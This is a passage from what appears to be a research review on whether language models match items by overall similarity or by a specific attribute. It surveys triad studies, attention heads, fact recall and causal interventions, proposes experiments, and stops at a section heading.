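Filtering, whether late or early, requires the model to test each candidate against a criterion. A simpler possibility is that the model picks the candidate that most resembles the target. For example, plums and peaches are both sweet and round, have stones, grow on trees, and appear in the same recipes. A language model learns from texts that mention these things, so its vectors for the two words are probably close together.

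Choosing by overall similarity requires only a simple mechanism. An attention head already compares vectors when it multiplies a query by a key. The model would not have to determine which attribute matters, find the target's value, or check it against each candidate's. The same procedure would work for groups that have no common name.

### Resemblance and agreement on one attribute

In the usual peach list, the two strategies give the same answer. Suppose that every item has only four attributes: kind, shape, size and surface. The plum agrees with the peach on the first three, the phone agrees on size alone, and the bus and the scooter agree on nothing. An invented list separates the strategies:

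| Item | Kind | Shape | Size | Surface | Agreements with peach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach (target) | Fruit | Round | Fits in a hand | Fuzzy | – |
| Tennis ball | Sports equipment | Round | Fits in a hand | Fuzzy | 3 |
| Watermelon | Fruit | Oval | Large | Smooth | 1 |
| Ladder | Tool | Long | Large | Smooth | 0 |

A model that counts agreements picks the tennis ball, and one that checks only the kind picks the watermelon. A single formula covers both:

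$$S(c) = \sum_a w_a\,[\,c \text{ agrees with the target on } a\,]$$

Here $S(c)$ is the score of candidate $c$, $w_a$ is the weight of attribute $a$, and the bracket is 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. With every weight at 1, the tennis ball beats the watermelon 3 to 1. If the weight for kind rises above 3 and the others stay at 1, the watermelon wins, although shape, size and surface still affect the scores. If the other weights are zero, the model matches on kind alone. Overall similarity and attribute agreement are two ends of a scale, and a model could fall anywhere between them.

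The weighting in real vectors comes mostly from text. "Peach" and "tennis ball" seldom appear in similar sentences, so a model may well place the peach closer to the watermelon. Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

### Triads and odd-one-out questions

Cognitive scientists often measure similarity with triads, in which a person decides which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, applied 2,539 triads to 32 open models with up to about nine billion parameters. They obtained choices in two ways. They fed each word to the model by itself and picked the option whose vector had the higher cosine similarity to that of the third word. They also put the question to the models trained to follow instructions. The table gives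 the share of choices that agreed with the majority of human raters, using the layer with the best score for the vectors:

| Model | Choice from vectors | Answer to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 69% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 82% |

The average person agreed with the majority 82 percent of the time, so the closest vector predicts human choices about as well as another person does. Larger models' answers predict them equally well. We would expect this if those models had learned to base their answers on the distances between their vectors.

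For Qwen-2.5-7B, the vectors and the answers each agreed with people on 79 percent of triads, but these equal scores do not show that the two made the same choices. They could agree with each other on anywhere from 58 to 100 percent of triads, or about 67 percent if their errors were unrelated. A better test would compare the two choices triad by triad.

One result suggests that a model's answers can differ from the choices its vectors imply. For the larger of two small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, the vectors matched people's choices on 71 percent of triads, but the answers the model gave after reasoning in writing matched on 80 percent. Linhardt and colleagues caution that the model's mathematical training might also explain the gap.

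In one triad used by Linhardt and colleagues, most people say that "meow" is closer to "cat" than "rat" is, but in every pretrained model tested, the vector for "rat" is closer. For "dryer", people choose "lint", while the closer vector is the one for "dishwasher". Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes judge by association in cases where the models' vectors group words by type, though they draw no firm conclusion from a few examples. If the pattern is general, it supports the similarity account, because the closest vector would usually belong to an item of the same kind, and a model could answer most "same kind" questions correctly without any separate test of kind.

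Odd-one-out questions allow a similar shortcut. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) computes the similarity of each pair in a set of three objects and picks the object outside the most similar pair. For a crow, a sparrow and a ship, this procedure should pick the ship without using the category "bird". The researchers compared its choices with human judgments on more than 450,000 such sets. But neither these sets nor the triads specify an attribute, so overall similarity is a valid way to answer. They can show that similarity would be enough for a task, but not that a model relies on it when given a narrower question.

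### Penguins, bees and invented properties

Rodriguez and colleagues designed their "daxable" questions to test whether models rely on similarity or category membership. For each of 44 categories, they paired the members with an equal number of non-members. Half of the non-members were the most similar to the category they could find, and half the least similar. They measured similarity in two ways, from the contexts in which words occur and from people's odd-one-out choices. On the second measure, a penguin scores 0.82 for similarity to birds and a bee scores 0.92. If birds are daxable, a model that relies on similarity should therefore extend the property to bees more readily than to penguins.

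The researchers tested four models with two to nine billion parameters, comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The more probable answer matched category membership in 79 to 85 percent of the pairs chosen with the human-based measure, and in 84 to 90 percent of those chosen with the context-based one. Similarity alone can't explain the pattern of answers. On average, the models favoured "Yes" even for members that were unlike their category. They rarely favoured it for similar non-members, although Llama-3-8B did on the human-based measure.

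Similarity does affect the probability of "Yes", though, among members and non-members alike. The correlation between the two was 0.59 to 0.68 on the human-based measure of similarity and 0.26 to 0.42 on the other measure. These correlations probably overstate the separate effect of similarity, because members also tend to resemble their category more than non-members do.

Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for directions inside the models that encode the judgment "B is a kind of A". If birds are daxable, the model should output "Yes" for robins and "No" for orchids. Copying the right directions from the robin prompt into the orchid prompt should change "No" to "Yes". This worked best at the last token of the second noun, in the early-middle to middle layers.

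The researchers trained the directions on a balanced mixture of pairs. They then tested them on pairs where the two cues conflict, such as members that are unlike their category and non-members that are like it. The scores below are the share of patches that gave the answer category membership predicts:

| Model | Human-based: mixed pairs | Human-based: conflicting pairs | Context-based: mixed pairs | Context-based: conflicting pairs |
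|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 80% | 63% | 86% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | 83% | 65% | 88% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80% | 63% | 87% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 67% | 90% | 85% |

If the directions carried only membership, scores on the conflicting pairs should be as high as on the mixed ones. If they carried only similarity, the patches should usually give the wrong answer on conflicting pairs, with scores far below 50 percent. The actual scores lie in between, and Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of information are entangled.

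The drop has another possible explanation. The scores on mixed pairs are close to the models' ordinary accuracy, so the directions may encode a provisional "yes" or "no" rather than the fact that a robin is a bird. The model could then represent membership elsewhere, unaffected by similarity, even though similarity influences its answer. Similarity influences the decision under either explanation, and this is the strongest evidence for the third account.

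Applying the findings from these questions to the peach question requires an inference. A daxable question compares an item with a category and asks for a yes or no, while the peach question compares two items and asks for a choice from a list. More importantly, nobody knows what "daxable" means, so a daxable question doesn't indicate which attribute matters. It is then reasonable to go by everything the item and the category have in common.

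### Attention heads that connect related words

Some attention heads could help models choose by similarity. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has a head in its second layer that attends from a word to others in the same category. This head, called L1H5 (layer 1, head 5, with layers numbered from zero), attends from "cat" to "dog" and "horse", and from "red" to "green" and "blue". It doesn't attend to the same word, even when that word is repeated. When the text contains no other word in the category, it attends to the start token.

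The head seems to use only what a word is, not where it stands. Averaging out the position information or the first attention layer has almost no effect on it. Its scores come mainly from a sum of the form

$$\text{score}(x,y) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(p_i\cdot x)(p_i\cdot y)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the vectors for two words, each $p_i$ is a direction, and $\lambda_i$ is its weight. Of the 64 weights, 33 are negative, so sharing those directions lowers the score. As an invented example, take three directions for "animal", "cat" and "dog", with weights of 1, −3 and −3. If "cat" is (2, 1, 0) and "dog" is (2, 0, 1), the score from "cat" to "dog" is 2 × 2 = 4. The score from "cat" to another "cat" is 4 − 3 = 1. The head thus favors words that are similar but not identical. When an experimenter shrinks the negative weights, it attends more to identical words and still groups words by category.

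In the peach question, such a head would keep the model from answering "peach", which is itself a fruit. The filter heads don't solve this problem. The head could attend from "peach" to "plum" but not to "peach" itself. A later head could then carry "plum" to the end of the prompt, and neither step would use the word "fruit".

More recently, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, a tool for inspecting attention heads, to find "fuzzy" induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These heads match words that are related but not identical. Some match a word with its translation or its opposite, and others match "aunt" with "uncle". In a poem, one head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query contains a feature for the "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key contains a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. After finding the match, the head copies information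 as an ordinary induction head does.

The poetry head matches words by their sound, which is a single attribute, so it is weaker evidence for overall similarity than the word "fuzzy" suggests. A head's query and key matrices determine which parts of two vectors count as a match, so two words can match in one head and not in another.

Luger and colleagues also describe an attention head that gives related items lower scores. They wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are all in a particular country when one is not. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between countries and their own cities averages 0.17. After the head converts them into queries and keys, the average is −0.47, compared with about zero for cities in other countries.

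This head shows why attention between related words, or its absence, does not establish whether a head helps answer a matching question. If a model were asked which of five cities is in France and this head attended to Madrid, the head could be promoting "Madrid" as the answer, helping to exclude it, or doing something unrelated to the question. The work on GPT-2 and the work on Claude did not test whether changing these heads changes the answer to a matching question. One could test this by ablating the heads in target-matching prompts and checking whether the model still tends to choose the candidate most like the target.

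### Matching a relation instead of an object

Psychologists use a task called relational match-to-sample to distinguish matching by resemblance from matching by something more abstract. A participant studies one or more samples and then chooses between two options. One option repeats the objects in the samples, and the other repeats a relation among them with new objects. Young children and apes tend to choose the repeated objects, but people shift towards the relation as they grow up.

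*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on this task. In a typical trial, two sample images share a pattern such as small, large, small, and the prompt calls each an "XXX". The model must say which of two further images is also an XXX. The relational match repeats the pattern with new shapes, while the object match reuses objects from the samples in a different pattern. Neither choice is strictly wrong, so the researchers report how often a model chooses the relational match. They ran 729 trials, each in both answer orders, to cancel out any bias toward one answer letter.

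GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relational match every time. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 32 percent of trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 43 percent, but prompting them to think step by step raised these figures to 83 and almost 100 percent. An earlier study by Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) documented failures on visual analogies and linked them to the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong to which object. Such failures have now mostly disappeared on simple patterns, although the two studies used different tests.

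A variation by Minegishi and colleagues comes closer to the peach question, because the samples agree on a single attribute. Both contain the same number of objects but differ in color and shape. If the samples show three red squares and three blue triangles, the relational match might show three green circles, and the object match five red squares. The researchers tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three open families, with 128 judgments per model:

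| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (2B, 9B) | 47.7% | 93.8% | 46 |
| Gemma-4 (E4B, 26B) | 26.6% | 57.0% | 30 |
| InternVL3 (8B, 38B) | 25.8% | 98.4% | 73 |

The larger Qwen and InternVL3 models clearly choose by number. The result for the larger Gemma model is less clear, since 57 percent is within the range guessing could produce on 128 judgments. It no longer favors the familiar objects, but it doesn't reliably choose by number either.

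The researchers compared the models' internal states for the four images at each layer, using the original color and size patterns. In two of the Qwen models, the object match was closer to the samples in the early layers, and the relational match was closer in the later layers. The change came about 45 percent of the way through the 4B model and 30 percent of the way through the 9B model. A model could therefore pick the image most similar to the samples in a late layer and still give the relational answer. The claim that a model chooses by overall similarity is testable only if it specifies the layer at which similarity is measured.

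To test what drives the choice, Minegishi and colleagues zeroed three attention heads in Gemma-4-26B. The rate of relational choices fell from 100 to 50 percent when the model answered directly, but stayed at 100 percent when it reasoned step by step. They interpret their results as competition between an object circuit and a relation circuit. But if the object circuit had taken over, the rate should have fallen well below 50 percent. A model that gives the same letter on every trial would score exactly 50 percent. Two of the three heads are also in one of the last layers, so the heads might help to produce the letter rather than detect the relation.

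This is less likely to be the full explanation because removing the same heads also reduced accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles whose answers are colored grids rather than letters. The drop was larger than the drop from removing random heads.

These experiments show that a neural network can choose a candidate that matches in a single respect over one that looks more familiar. This tendency can grow with model size, so small models may be a poor guide to larger ones. But the experiments can't show how a text model handles a list of words. The number of objects is visible in an image, whereas a text model must retrieve the fact that a plum is a fruit. Copying whole objects from the samples also biases the network towards the wrong answer more strongly than most word lists do. And the model must infer which attribute matters from a nonsense label, while a question about profession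 states it.

### When the question changes the attribute

The best way to answer the similarity account is to keep the items fixed and change the question, as in the design with Joan Sutherland. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) describes a triad task of this type, in which the model must choose which of two items is more like a third in size, or which is "a more similar kind of thing". The items vary in size within each category, so a model can't substitute one attribute for the other. If the target is a strawberry, for example, the options might be a watermelon and a thimble. The watermelon is the right answer for kind and the thimble for size, so a model that relies on one fixed measure of similarity can't get both right.

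But how similar a model judges two items to be can depend on the prompt. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), models judged the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. Their answers depended on whether the prompt labelled the numbers as integers or as strings of characters. For example, 100 and 900 differ by one character but are far apart in size, while 99 and 100 are close in size but share no characters. With the integer label, numerical distance fitted the judgments much better (a score of about 0.65) than the number of differing characters did (about 0.16).

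People shift their standards in a similar way. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that bears and whales are likely to share an anatomical property because both are mammals, while tigers and eagles might share a hunting habit because both are predators. The weights in the formula therefore depend on whether the question is about anatomy or hunting.

Changing the attribute can't rule out a measure of similarity that shifts in this way. To distinguish it from true attribute matching, an experimenter could keep the question fixed and vary the irrelevant resemblances. Take the question "Which is the same kind of thing as a peach?" with the watermelon as the right answer. One version of the list would include the tennis ball, and the other would replace it with a second tool. If the model compares only kinds, it should prefer the watermelon to the tennis ball about as strongly as it prefers the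 watermelon to the tool. If shape and surface still carry some weight, the preference should be weaker with the tennis ball. The logits would show this difference even if the model answers "watermelon" both times.

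## Whether attributes are retrieved before they are compared

A model that matches the peach with the plum by kind must use the fact that a peach is a fruit. It might form "fruit" as a separate value and then compare that value with each candidate's. But it could also match the two without forming the value, either because they are similar overall or because many sentences mention them together.

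A value is separate from the comparison if some internal state carries it and the comparison depends on that state. An experimenter who changes only that value, and nothing else about the target, should then see the answer change to match. Existing studies mostly show that models recall values or that they compare things, but seldom that the comparison uses the recalled value.

### Recalling a single fact

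Researchers have mostly studied recall with sentences that the model has to complete, such as "Shane Warne played the sport of". Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, summarize the account that took shape from about 2022:

1. As the model processes the name, its layers add facts about Warne to the vector at the last token of the name. Geva and colleagues (2023) called this enrichment.
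2. Attention heads carry information about the relation, here the playing of a sport, to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention at that token draws "cricket" out of what the earlier positions hold.

Later studies in the same summary describe a less orderly process, in which several contributions add up. For example, the name might make everything connected with Warne more likely, while the word "sport" makes all sports more likely, so "cricket" comes out highest because both contribute to it. That would be enough to complete the sentence, but "cricket" would stand out only once the contributions had been added at the last token. A comparison needs the value earlier, while there are still layers left to use it.

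Popovič and Färber trained linear probes to identify the relation between two things from the outputs of attention heads, just before the model names the second thing. They tested four models with one to eight billion parameters. With five relations to choose from and five examples of each, the probes identified the relation correctly up to 91 percent of the time. They did much worse when they received only what the heads had drawn from the first name, so the rest of the sentence seems to supply much of the information about the relation. In the Sutherland question, the word "profession" would supply this information.

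The probes' results varied widely across 16 relations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 99 percent for the constellation an object belongs to and 40 percent for "part of". The probes made more false alarms on relations between things that tend to be connected in several ways, such as a peach and a plum. The researchers did not intervene on the signals the probes detected, so the study doesn't show whether the models used them.

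### Asking the model to recall first

The instruction to recall people's nationalities, which made the filter heads' queries more effective in Llama-70B, also bears on retrieval. Sen Sharma and colleagues put it before the list, with the question still after it, and used a similar line for landmarks. The causality scores rose in both of the models they tested this way:

| Model and question | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
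|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, nationality | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| Llama-70B, country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.670 |
| Gemma-27B, nationality | 0.305 | 0.404 |
| Gemma-27B, country of a landmark | 0.410 | 0.455 |

With about 512 trials per score, chance could account for Gemma's small gain on landmarks but is an unlikely explanation for the other three.

The instruction names no particular nationality, so the model can't mark anyone as a match while it reads the list, but it can make each person's nationality more prominent in the vectors that the filter heads later search. The researchers conclude that the heads work better when those vectors already contain the relevant facts. We would expect this if the model retrieves the candidates' attributes before comparing them.

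Tokens at the end of the prompt can also attend to the instruction, though, so it might have strengthened the query instead. One could check this by copying the candidates' vectors from a prompt with the instruction into a prompt without it. If the score for nationality still rose to about 0.62, the gain would come from the candidates' vectors. Another useful control would be an instruction to recall the people's professions, which should help less with a question about nationality.

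Llama-70B answered nearly all the nationality questions correctly without any priming, so the lower scores without the instruction don't mean that the facts were missing. The model may normally match nationalities partly through components other than these heads. Because the prompts have no target, the test doesn't show how a model would retrieve a target's value.

### Finding and changing a birth year

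Questions about quantities come closer to target matching, because neither value appears in the prompt. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) used questions such as whether Cristiano Ronaldo was born before Lionel Messi. They first asked Llama-3-8B for people's birth and death years and the latitudes of places, and discarded every person or place it got wrong. With the best of ten wordings, the model then compared birth years correctly 75.6 percent of the time, death years 74.8 percent and latitudes 56.0 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so being able to state both values was often not enough for the model to compare them correctly.

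To find out how the model represents a year, the researchers took its vectors at the last token of each name and applied partial least squares. This method looks for directions in one set of data that predict another. For a single quantity, the first direction is

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert = 1} \mathrm{cov}(Xw,\, y) = \frac{X^{T}y}{\lVert X^{T}y\rVert}$$

Each row of $X$ is one person's vector and $y$ lists the birth years, all measured from their averages. Principal component analysis looks instead for the direction in which the vectors vary most, whether or not that variation has anything to do with birth years. An invented example with two entries per vector shows the difference:

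| Person | First entry | Second entry | Birth year, from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 5 | −20 |
| B | −1 | −5 | −10 |
| C | 1 | −5 | +10 |
| D | 2 | 5 | +20 |

The second entry varies more, so principal component analysis would choose it. Partial least squares multiplies each entry by the birth year and adds up the results, which gives 100 for the first entry and 0 for the second, so it chooses the first. One unit of that entry corresponds to ten years. The method then repeats the search on whatever the first direction leaves unexplained. With five directions, El-Shangiti and colleagues accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in each of the three quantities.

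So far this shows only that the years are decodable. To test whether the model uses them, the researchers left the first person alone and shifted the vector at the last token of the second person's name:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

In the invented example, an α of 1 should make the model treat Person B as born ten years later. For each layer, the researchers measured the share of answers that changed and compared it with the effect of a random direction.

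For birth and death years, the learned direction changed clearly more answers than the random one. The gap was narrower for latitude, as expected, since the model's latitude comparisons were little better than guesses. The effect was confined to roughly the first half of the layers. For birth years, it peaked around layer 11 in Mistral-7B and around layers 3 and 12 in Qwen2.5-7B, and it had disappeared by about layer 16 in both. By then the model has presumably moved the relevant information to a later token.

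This is fairly direct evidence that a recalled value affects a comparison, but counting changed answers is an imprecise way to measure the effect. Ronaldo was born in 1985 and Messi in 1987, so the right answer to the question is yes. Changing Messi's birth year to 1997 should not affect that answer, while changing it to 1977 should reverse it. A count of changed answers would include reversals that don't follow from the new birth year. A random direction is also a weak control, because most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have little to do with the answer.

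The direction that partial least squares finds at the end of the second name might partly reflect a tendency to answer "yes". In a question of the form "Was A born before B?", "yes" is more likely to be right when B has a late birth year. The model has already read A's name by the time it reaches the end of B's, so it may have begun the comparison by then.

Asking "Was A born after B?" with the same direction would distinguish the two possibilities. If the model uses the year, making B younger should push it towards "no" on this question, whereas a tendency to say yes would push it towards "yes" on both questions.

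The river questions showed, though, that small models don't always rely on the values they can recall.

### Learning to compare stored facts

Researchers who train a model from scratch control which facts and comparisons it sees. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained a model this way on invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with a birth date, a college major and four other attributes. The model learned to state nearly all the birth dates and 98 percent of the majors. The researchers then gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" rank and fine-tuned the model to say whether one person's major was luckier than another's. They did the same for birth months. The fine-tuning questions covered half of the people, and the test questions covered the other half.

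| Comparison | Baseline | Direct answer | Both values written out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth months | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Majors | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

The model could state people's majors and learn the ranking, since it was nearly always right once it had written the majors down. But it could not apply the ranking to majors it had to retrieve internally. Training on a mixture of written-out and direct examples didn't help it answer directly (55.0 percent on majors). Even with a larger model and 2.5 million training examples, direct comparisons of majors were barely better than guesses.

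GPT-4 had similar trouble in 2023. It gave the right birth dates for 99 percent of the celebrities in one test, but correctly compared the birth dates of people born between 1900 and 1950 only 71.1 percent of the time. For those born between 1900 and 1910, the figure was 52.3 percent. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the amount of relevant training data explains the drop. Dates within one decade are also closer together, which may make them harder to compare.

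They presented the weakness as possibly inherent to language models. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, showed that a transformer can overcome it with enough training. They trained an eight-layer model on basic facts and conclusions drawn from them, and continued long after it had memorized the training data. Eventually it began to answer new questions correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. On comparisons, it succeeded even with facts that had never been compared in training. Its lower layers retrieve the two facts in parallel, which leaves the upper layers free to compare them.

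The model did less well on chained questions, such as when Barack's wife was born. Its accuracy on new combinations of facts it had already seen in chains became almost perfect, but only after about 50 times as many training steps as it needed to memorize the data. Accuracy on facts that had never been part of a chain was still zero after two million steps. The lower layers find Barack's wife and the upper layers then look up Michelle's birth year, so the upper layers need their own copy of that fact. Training doesn't encourage the model to store this second copy if the fact is never used in the second step of a chain.

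The peach question resembles a comparison in that a model can look up what a peach is and what a plum is at the same time. To answer a question about who has the same profession as Joan Sutherland's husband, a model would have to identify the husband before looking up his profession.

Wang and colleagues propose that grokking occurs because training favors circuits that store fewer facts, and a circuit that applies a rule doesn't have to store every conclusion. The same reasoning suggests that a model should learn to match items by retrieving each item's value and then comparing the values. To match 1,000 items by kind, a model that retrieves and compares has to store 1,000 facts, while one that memorizes every pair has to store 499,500.

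However, a later study of chained questions, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), finds that a model may grok without reasoning through this type of circuit, or acquire the circuit without grokking. It also finds that a model that had not grokked followed the same reasoning path as one that had, as long as the questions resembled its training data. Success on new questions is therefore not proof that a model retrieves the intermediate fact.

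A model trained on ordinary text may or may not be able to compare two stored values internally. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments show that storing the values doesn't guarantee this ability, but experiments by Wang and colleagues show that a transformer can learn it.

### Whether every question uses the same stored fact

Even a model that retrieves "fruit" may not retrieve it in the same way for every question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts, such as capitals and official languages, through 105 saved stages of the training of OLMo-3-7B. They tested each fact in six formats:

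- completing a sentence
- filling in a blank
- answering an open question
- choosing from four options
- choosing the option that is wrong
- judging a statement true or false

In 47.9 percent of 1,031 cases, a model that could retrieve a fact in one format failed in another format it had learned to handle. If all six formats drew on one stored fact, the model should have succeeded in both.

However, the researchers used a lenient criterion, counting a format as learned once the model could reliably retrieve a quarter of the facts in it. Some of the failures could therefore reflect a weak grasp of the format rather than a separately stored fact.

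Facts that emerged in a generation task, where the model has to produce the answer, also generally carried over to a second format more often than facts that emerged in a discrimination task, which is a multiple choice or true-or-false question. Excluding true-or-false questions as the second format, the rates were 40 to 90 percent for generation tasks and 3 to 42 percent for discrimination tasks. A model that picks "plum" from a list may therefore be unable to answer that a plum is a fruit. An open question about each item's value is a stricter check of the model's knowledge, but it may not test the same retrieval as the list does.

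Elhelo and colleagues then searched three models for components that support one fact in one format. In OLMo-2-7B, they removed such components for facts about official languages. Accuracy on the targeted fact and format fell by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the format. It fell by at most 8 percent on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format. They also replaced the country's name in the prompt with meaningless placeholders. Copying in the components' activations from the intact prompt restored 69 to 102 percent of the lost accuracy.

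The search would have missed a shared retrieval step, however, because it penalized any effect on other formats and could not assign the same component to two formats. Suppose that the early layers look up France's language once, and that different later components turn "French" into a word, a letter or a "true". Removing the early lookup would harm every format, so the search would select the later components instead. Copying their activations would still restore the answer, because those activations already contain the result of the lookup. The experiment shows that parts of the process are specific to a format, but it does not rule out a shared first step.

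On a scale where 0 means the components can be removed without side effects, the average score was 0.21 for discrimination tasks and 0.11 for generation tasks. List matching is a discrimination task, so it might share more components with other formats than an open question does.

Models seem to draw on several formats at once when they reason in writing. For landmarks in Gemma-2-9B, removing the most damaging set of components from another format lowered accuracy by at most 8 percent when the model answered directly, and by 11 to 31 percent when it reasoned first. This could partly explain why models compare things better after writing the values down, although Elhelo and colleagues did not test comparisons.

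### Two names for one person

If retrieval were a single step that led from any name to the person, the script of the name should make little difference. Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, tested this with 601 pairs of names for the same person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym. Each name had an established form in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. For comparison, they paired each person with someone else, nearly always of the same occupation. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B was right when the question was in Marathi:

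| Scripts of the two names | Same person | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Both Devanagari | 8.5% | 99.8% |
| Devanagari, then Latin | 29.4% | 99.1% |
| Latin, then Devanagari | 35.0% | 99.8% |
| Both Latin | 35.1% | 99.7% |

With 374 pairs in Malayalam, which has a different script and belongs to a different language family, the model recognized only 5.3 percent of the matches. But its logit for "yes" minus its logit for "no" was higher for a true match than for a false one about 92.5 percent of the time. The model evidently had useful information about the names, but its threshold for answering "yes" was too high.

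Gopal and colleagues confirmed this on the Marathi questions with both names in Devanagari. Adding a constant to the yes-minus-no score raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on matches and non-matches, from 52.5 to 87.9 percent. A probe on the model's internal states reached 93.3 percent, so the constant closed 87 percent of the gap between the original accuracy and the probe's. The script also slightly affected how well the scores separated matches from non-matches. Most of the drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence against a common retrieval step.

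The model may not have needed to retrieve the person. A classifier that used only the spelling of the names also scored 93.3 percent. When the researchers chose false matches with more similar names, its score fell to 79.6 percent, while a probe on the model's states still reached 90.8 percent. The states therefore contain information beyond these simple measures of spelling, but the researchers note that familiarity or subtler spelling patterns could explain the difference.

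To find where the script matters, Gopal and colleagues took prompts with both names in Devanagari and patched in states from prompts with at least one Latin name. They selected items that the model got wrong in the first case and right in the second, which left only 12 to 24 per language. The table shows the average change in the yes-minus-no score:

| Patched position | Marathi | Hindi | English |
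|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| Second name | 2.66 | 3.16 | 2.85 |

The second position still mattered more when the researchers reversed the order of the names or used made-up names. It is the first place where the model can access both names, so the patch may affect the comparison more than the retrieval of either person's attributes. Copying attention outputs also had a much larger effect than copying MLP outputs (5.41 against 0.51 in Marathi), which fits a transfer of information between tokens better than a new lookup at the second name.

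Part of the effect could come from the patch making "yes" more likely, whoever the source prompt is about. In Marathi, a patch from a prompt about the right person raised the score by 2.09 more than a patch from a prompt about the wrong person. Hindi and English showed no clear difference. Gopal and colleagues describe the second name as a place where interventions work, not as the place where a fact is stored.

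El-Shangiti and colleagues also intervened at the second name, so their result has the same ambiguity. A state at that position may hold the second person's birth year, the result of comparing it with the first person's, or both.

### Changing only the target's value

The peach question presents this problem too, because the target comes after the list. By the time the model reaches "peach", it can already have begun to compare. A decisive experiment would have to change the target's value without bringing in the result of a comparison. The following design is an illustration based on the question about Joan Sutherland's profession, where the right answer is Marley and the other options are Fonteyn, Armstrong and Warne:

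1. Run the model on a short text about Chris Hadfield, a Canadian astronaut, with no list and no question. His vector then can't contain the result of any comparison.
2. Replace only the profession part of the vector at "Sutherland" with the profession part of Hadfield's vector, using directions found by a method such as distributed alignment search. If the model uses this value, its answer should change from Marley to Armstrong.
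3. Save the filter heads' queries at the end of this run, and copy them into a prompt that asks for the actor among Meryl Streep, Sally Ride, Édith Piaf and Pelé. If they carry the criterion "astronaut", the model should choose Ride.
4. Repeat the second step, but hold the filter heads' queries at their original values. If the answer goes back to Marley, the new profession affects the choice through those queries.

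The last step is needed because the criterion and the choice could both change without one causing the other. The main outcomes of the second and third steps would mean the following:

| Criterion in the queries | Choice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to astronaut | Armstrong | The model retrieves a value and probably uses it as the criterion |
| Stays the same | Armstrong | The value affects the choice by another route |
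| Changes to astronaut | Marley | The model forms the criterion but relies on something else |
| Stays the same | Marley | The model doesn't use this value, or the intervention missed it |

Two controls would make the result more convincing. Copying the profession part of Ella Fitzgerald's vector into Sutherland's should change nothing, because both women were singers. When the question asks about nationality, the astronaut patch should leave the answer as Warne. A model that matches by overall similarity would shift towards Armstrong whichever attribute the question names, because the patch makes Sutherland more like him.

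It could be hard to choose which layer to intervene on. In the RAVEL experiments on Llama2-7B, the directions for a city's country affected other attributes much less at layer 16 than at layer 8. But in the birth-year experiments, on models of similar size, interventions stopped working at around layer 16. If target matching follows the same pattern, an early patch would also change Sutherland's other attributes, and a late one would come after the model had read his profession.

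Patching several layers at once might help. Gopal and colleagues seldom changed an answer by intervening at a single layer, but they corrected 50 to 71 percent of the selected items by patching both names and the question mark across layers 12 to 17.

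## Whether one mechanism serves different attributes, questions and models

Most of the evidence about filter heads comes from one model, Llama-70B, and from questions that ask for an object of a given category. A general matching mechanism would also have to match people by profession or nationality, such as singers or Australians, work in other languages, and support answers other than the name of an item.

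### Shared heads and portable criteria

Even if two tasks use the same attention heads, a criterion copied from one task might not work in the other. The heads could represent "fruit" one way when the model picks an item and another way when it counts items.

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested both claims on their six tasks. To test for shared heads, they located heads with one task and used them to copy queries between two prompts from another task. To test for portable criteria, they copied queries from one task into a different one, for example from "Find the fruit" into "How many vehicles are in this list?" The transfer succeeds if the model answers with the number of fruits. The possible results point to different explanations:

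| Same heads work | Copied criterion works | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | One mechanism, with criteria in a common format |
| Yes | No | The same heads, with criteria in a form specific to each task |
| No | No | Separate mechanisms, or a search that missed the shared heads |

Ablation could add to this evidence. Removing the heads located with one of two tasks should impair both tasks if they rely on the same mechanism, but only that task if they rely on separate ones. The published ablations removed each task's own heads, so they show whether a task depends on its heads, but not whether two tasks depend on the same ones.

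### From objects to people, places and sounds

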